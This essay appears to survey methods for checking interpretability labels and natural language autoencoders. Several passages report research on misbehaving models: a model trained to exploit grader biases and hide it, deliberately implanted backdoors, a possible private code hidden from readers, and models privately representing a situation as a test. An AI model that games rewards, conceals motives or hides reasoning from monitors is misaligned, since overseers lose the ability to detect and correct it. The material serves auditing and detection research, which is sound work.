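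For labels, independence does not mean that people and scorers should often disagree. Good instruments will agree on most good labels because the labels are good. Independence concerns the bad ones: a scorer's failure to notice a bad label should not make it more likely that a person fails to notice it too. In symbols, for labels that are in fact bad,

P(both approve) = P(scorer approves) × P(person approves)

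Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are bad. The scorer approves half of the bad labels, the person approves 60% of them, and both approve every good label. With the scorer alone, 100 of the 900 approved labels are bad, or 11%. If the errors are independent, both approve only 30% of the bad labels, so 60 of the 860 labels that pass both checks are bad, or 7%. But if the person approves every bad label that the scorer approved, 100 of the 900 are still bad. The human check then removes no bad labels, even though the person alone would catch 40% of the original 200.

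Researchers can test whether the scorer and the person make independent mistakes by planting bad labels. If there are 100 bad labels, the approval rates are those above, and the mistakes are independent, the scorer and the person should both approve about 30 of the same labels, give or take 5. If they both approve the same 45, many of their mistakes have a common cause.

| What a person and a scorer may share | Errors that both may miss | How to separate them |
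|---|---|---|
| Examples that activate the feature | Labels that are too broad | Show the person inputs that fit the label, including near misses |
| One body of text | Triggers that the text does not contain | Take the person's inputs from a different source |
| The explainer's summary or the scorer's verdict | Whatever the model overlooked | Record the person's verdict before showing either |
| Familiar concepts | Features that match no familiar concept | Add a test that doesn't depend on anyone recognising a concept |

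Hiring more raters fixes none of these problems if they all use the same interface. A research team can easily change the shared examples, text and summaries, which are part of the study design. The influence of familiar concepts is much harder to remove, since language models learn from what people write and may well produce the same labels that people find natural. Measuring how the model's output changes when someone alters the feature would be less affected by that influence, provided the researchers say in advance what change they expect if the label is correct.

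## Which checks do not rest on a person finding the label plausible?

A rater and an explainer that favour the same familiar concepts can accept the same wrong label. Some tests avoid this problem because their result doesn't depend on how convincing the label sounds. Researchers can change a feature and measure the effect on the model's output, try a labelling method on units they built themselves, or use the labels in a task where success can be measured. People still make choices in all of these tests, but they make most of them before the result comes in.

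### Swapping a neuron's activation

A neuron may be active on every mention of a year without anything later in the model depending on it. Huang and colleagues, whose audit of GPT-2 XL labels found low precision and recall, therefore also tested whether labelled neurons affect what the model writes. They used an interchange intervention, which replaces a neuron's activation on one input with its activation on another. Their illustration is a neuron with the label "years" and the prompt "The year after Y is":

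1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run the model on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. Read the model's answer.

Without the swap, the answer to the second prompt is 2024. If the model takes the year from this neuron, the swap should change the answer to 2001. For a base prompt b, a source prompt s and a neuron a, the label passes when

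output(b, with a set to its value on s) = output(s)

The share of prompt pairs that pass is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The researchers chose a few common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, which cover about 80,000 of the labels. For each concept, they wrote two tasks that the model could already do, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital. They then swapped larger and larger groups of neurons, starting with those whose labels had the highest scores for the concept. For comparison, they also swapped random groups of the same size, and groups whose recorded activations best tracked the concept's words.

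The neurons chosen by activation had by far the strongest effect. Those chosen by label did about as well as random ones on most tasks. For numbers, the labels beat chance but were still far behind the recorded activations. So neurons could influence the tasks, but the labels were a poor guide to which ones mattered.

The result is weaker evidence against any single label. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping one neuron changed the model's behaviour, and even their best groups contained hundreds of neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of them represent something related to the fact. A neuron with an accurate label can therefore fail the swap test because other neurons carry the same information. GPT-4 also wrote these labels to describe when neurons are active, not what they do.

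Turning a label into a prediction still requires human judgement. To test the label "years", a person has to write a prompt and decide what the model's answer should become after the swap. Huang and colleagues regard one task in which the swap works as strong evidence for a label, while each failure only reduces confidence in it, since another task might have worked. A researcher who keeps trying tasks until one succeeds could make many labels pass, so the tasks need to be fixed in advance.

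### Features that look alike and act differently

Intervening on a feature can expose errors in its label that raters would miss. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed a feature labelled "references to coffee", the model stopped writing "coffin", which a reader of the label would not have expected.

In 2026 Anthropic assembled ten groups of three to five features. The features in each group had similar descriptions, but only one changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features seemed related to blue, based on the words they promoted most. One of them was not specific to blue, either in the text that activated it or in its later effects. Someone guessing from the descriptions would pick the effective feature between a fifth and a third of the time. The researchers built these groups to be confusing, so they don't indicate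 how often features with similar labels have different effects, but they do show that a reasonable label can fail to identify which feature changes the answer.

Researchers can also miss effects they don't think to measure. In a 2024 study, Anthropic steered features related to social and political topics, then tested the model on nine forms of social bias, opinions on abortion and immigration, and general knowledge. Some features changed bias scores on subjects their labels did not mention. The general-knowledge questions served as a control for overall damage to the model from steering, which could change a bias score without confirming the feature's label.

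Goodfire's November 2026 study of neurons tested descriptions more directly, by intervening on the model. Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its activations with ones that a judge model had predicted from the description. For strong activations, the only range the test covers, this undid 73% of the damage that the best possible substitute would have undone. If switching a neuron off raised the loss by 0.010, for example, and the best possible substitute undid 0.008 of that, the predicted activations would undo about 0.006. No person or model gives an opinion on the description in this test. It is also harder to pass than yes-or-no detection, because the predicted activations have to be about the right size.

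The researchers also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions name something the neurons respond to, but it doesn't test for exceptions or omissions. For example, if the pet neuron were labeled "dog", a passage full of references to dogs would still activate it strongly.

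Software can run interventions on a scale that no human check could match. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a public website, records how the open model Qwen3-8B answered "Who are you?" when the site's makers pushed each of its 442,368 neurons up and then down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model presented itself as someone or something other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus. But a language model sorted and described the replies, and no person has checked its work. Running the interventions doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, but 884,736 replies are of little use without a summary, and a machine-written summary needs checking as much as any other machine-written label. The effects may also be specific to that one question.

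### Units that researchers build themselves

Researchers can compare a method's label with the correct one when they have built the unit themselves, because they know the correct label in advance, which they don't for learned features.

FIND, a benchmark that Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues published in 2023, is a collection of such units. Some are mathematical functions, some transform text, and some imitate neurons that respond to a chosen concept. A language model can try any input on a unit and see the output, but it can't look inside. To investigate a unit built to respond to ground transportation, the model might try "tree", "happiness" and "car", notice the response to "car", and then try planes and boats to find out where the concept ends. Raters who see only activating examples can't search for near misses in this way.

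Language models often found a unit's main behaviour but tended to miss local exceptions, such as a range of numbers on which a function behaved differently. The best model failed to accurately describe almost half of the functions. These exceptions matter because learned features have them too. For example, the "sta" feature did not activate on "state".

In 2024 an overlapping group of researchers tested MAIA, their AI agent for labelling the neurons of image networks, on artificial neurons. They built these from software that finds named objects in photographs. Some neurons responded to one concept, some to either of two, and some to a concept only if another was also present. People who compared descriptions of these neurons with their true functions usually preferred MAIA's to those of an older automated method, and considered them about as good as human experts' descriptions.

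MAIA did much worse on learned neurons, with one of the lowest average correlations of the five methods tested in the crowd study by Oikarinen and colleagues. The results are not directly comparable, because the test on built units measures whether a description names the right concept, while the crowd study measures how well it fits the whole range of activations. Still, they are a reason not to assume that success on built units carries over to learned ones.

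A labelling method that succeeds on built units might still fail on learned features. A built unit has a short, correct description because someone started from one, while a learned feature may have none. Built units also tend to be inactive when their concept is absent, whereas learned features often respond weakly to loosely related inputs. And because people choose the concepts, a benchmark is unlikely to contain any that people lack a word for. Failure on built units is therefore strong evidence against a labelling method, but success is only a minimum requirement.

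Built units are easy to produce in large numbers, but a person or model still has to decide whether a description matches the true function. If a method describes the ground transportation unit as responding to "road transportation", a judge who accepts the match has overlooked trains. Comparing two phrases is easier than comparing a phrase with a feature's behaviour, but the judge may still accept near-synonyms too readily. If the wording is in doubt, researchers can apply both descriptions to the same inputs, including some about trains, and count how often the results differ.

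The same units could also supply near-miss labels for testing raters. For example, "transportation" is too broad by construction for the ground transportation unit.

### Labels at work

Another check is whether labels help someone do a job. The largest interpretability teams have moved towards this standard. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring progress empirically. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, from decomposing whole models into interpretable parts to research that could help safety work within 6 to 18 months.

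In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons this way in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons in open models, using the passages that activate each neuron most strongly, its machine-written description, and a readout of what it adds to the model's output. The neurons needed no further training.

| Job | Result for the chosen neurons |
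|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | Generally better than keyword or similarity search, usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples |
| Steering a model's behaviour | About as good as trained methods |
| Auditing fine-tuned models | Helped an auditor find hidden behaviours |

The detection result suggests that feature labels are most useful when there are too few labelled examples of harmful text to train a classifier. Picking neurons by description then works better than a keyword search. Someone with enough examples should generally train a classifier instead. The hidden behaviours included backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears. Researchers had deliberately trained these behaviours into the models, so the auditor's findings could be compared with known answers.

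These results support the selection procedure as a whole, and the descriptions were only one part of it. The selection might have depended mostly on the passages or the output readouts. Repeating it with the descriptions shuffled among neurons would show how much the descriptions contributed.

A label can also be useful without being accurate. A neuron labelled "threats" that also responds to insults might detect harmful text better than one that responds only to threats. Good detection would then show that the neuron was a good choice, but a reader who trusted the label would still be wrong about what the neuron responds to. The result also applies only to the few neurons selected for the task, not to the thousands whose labels nobody used.

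Measuring success also depends on human judgement, because somebody has to decide which test passages count as harmful. But people can read those passages in full and judge them without a theory of what a neuron represents.

### Explanations written afresh

All of these tests rely on each feature having one label that is written once and reused. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) uses neither features nor fixed labels. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) reads the subject model's internal state at one token and one layer, then writes a new explanation of it, several short paragraphs long.

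An NLA has two parts, both of which begin as copies of the subject model. The verbalizer receives the internal state h and writes an explanation z. The reconstructor reads only z and tries to rebuild h. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt state:

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

Here R is the reconstructor. To report the quality of the reconstruction, the researchers compare this error with that of always guessing the average state h̄:

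fraction of variance explained = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

A value of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their explanations do not account for 20% to 40% of the variation.

Before the main training, both parts were trained on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was instructed to imagine what a language model would be processing as it read a passage. This brought the fraction to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for text that improved the reconstruction.

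That reward does not depend on whether the explanation is true. A sentence, true or false, affects the reward only if it changes the reconstruction. A private code between the two parts could therefore receive as much reward as plain English. In some early runs without the practice summaries, the explanations became garbled while the reconstruction improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code in the finished NLAs by rewording the explanations, reordering their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

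A readable explanation can still be wrong. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Such an error may even help the reconstructor, because it points to roughly the right subject. On average, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as the reconstruction improved, as one would expect if the reward depends little on whether claims are true.

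### How the case studies were checked

Since the training offers no guarantee, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main examples by other means. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The NLA's explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's internal state. When this steering was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as its rhyme and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were incoherent.

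That edit contained the word "mouse", so it might just have made the word more likely. Another experiment avoids this objection. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after random steering of the same kind, although the edit contained no request for odd numbers. This is better evidence that the explanation had captured something the model was using. However, the behaviour was fragile and did not reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

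Other checks relied on records outside the model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. Reading the training data is enough to confirm this finding, whether or not the explanations were accurate.

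In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the tool's result. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an output, supported this account by showing that a feature for "ends in 91" contributed more than one for "ends in 92". The effects the graph measures are independent evidence, but interpreting them still depends on feature labels, the kind of label that needed checking.

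These are selected cases, so they can't show how often an NLA's suggestions are right. A test with a known answer comes closer. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in the system grading its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. AI agents then investigated the model. Agents with an NLA could identify the root cause of its behaviour without seeing the training data. Labelled SAE features did not reliably help, because they pointed to individual quirks such as the chocolate rather than their shared motive.

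The comparison has some limits. The NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained traces of the relevant training, while the SAE learned only from general text. An NLA trained on a later layer did not mention the motive. The measure of success also depended on human judgment, because two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the automatic grader until it matched their grades. They added a rule to credit evidence from the model's internals, which is reasonable but favours tools that provide it.

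### What would a spot-check of an NLA sample?

With an SAE, a reviewer can draw 400 labels from a list of a million. An NLA has no such list, because it produces an explanation only when someone applies it to a particular token in a particular text, and it can produce a different one if run again. The population is every explanation it could produce, so a sample is meaningful only once someone specifies the texts.

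The choice of which text to sample matters more for NLA explanations than for fixed labels. A random sample of ordinary web text would show only how reliable the explanations are for that kind of text. People use NLAs mainly to investigate transcripts in which a model did something strange, and the error rate there could be quite different.

The reviewer also has to decide whether to count explanations or individual claims. An explanation contains many claims, some true and some false, so a single verdict would hide most of the information. Counting claims separately makes the sample look larger than it is. Suppose a reviewer checks 300 explanations with ten claims each, and the correlation between the errors of two claims in the same explanation is 0.2. The 3,000 claims are equivalent to 3,000/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 1,070, independent ones. Explanations of neighbouring tokens overlap too,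 so 300 from one transcript would provide far less information than 300 from different transcripts.

A reviewer can check only some of the claims. Reading the passage will show whether it mentions a Korean king, but not whether the model was planning a rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured false claims only among statements about the text. They found that broad themes were more often right than specific details, and that claims recurring across several tokens were more often true. No sample of claims about the text can confirm that these patterns also hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

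The researchers faced this problem when they used an NLA to detect whether Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a test without mentioning it. They explained 50 random tokens from each transcript, and an automatic grader marked the transcript if any explanation referred to being tested. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

That agreement is weaker evidence about whole transcripts than it seems. If the grader wrongly marked 3% of explanations, and its mistakes were independent, it would mark 1 − 0.97^50, or 78%, of transcripts with 50 explanations and nothing to find. It marked only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. These control transcripts show that false alarms must be much rarer than 3% on such text, which the hand grading did not show.

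Neither check shows that the explanations were right about the model. To test this, the researchers made the test prompts more realistic and, separately, steered the model towards or away from representing the situation as a test. The NLA's measurements generally moved in the expected direction, even where the model's own words gave no sign of suspicion. The researchers conclude that the measurements can be used to compare conditions, but not that a reading of 20% means the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

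Compute also limits how much anyone can sample. Training an NLA for the open model Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, after the practice stage. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens. That is about the practical limit, and a person could read only a small part of it.

A reviewer can check some fixed labels today, and other people can rely on those labels for as long as the features last. An NLA generates new explanations, so earlier spot-checks can support only the method, and only on texts like those in the sample. Anyone who wants to act on a particular explanation has to test it then, with an intervention, a changed prompt or a search of the training data.
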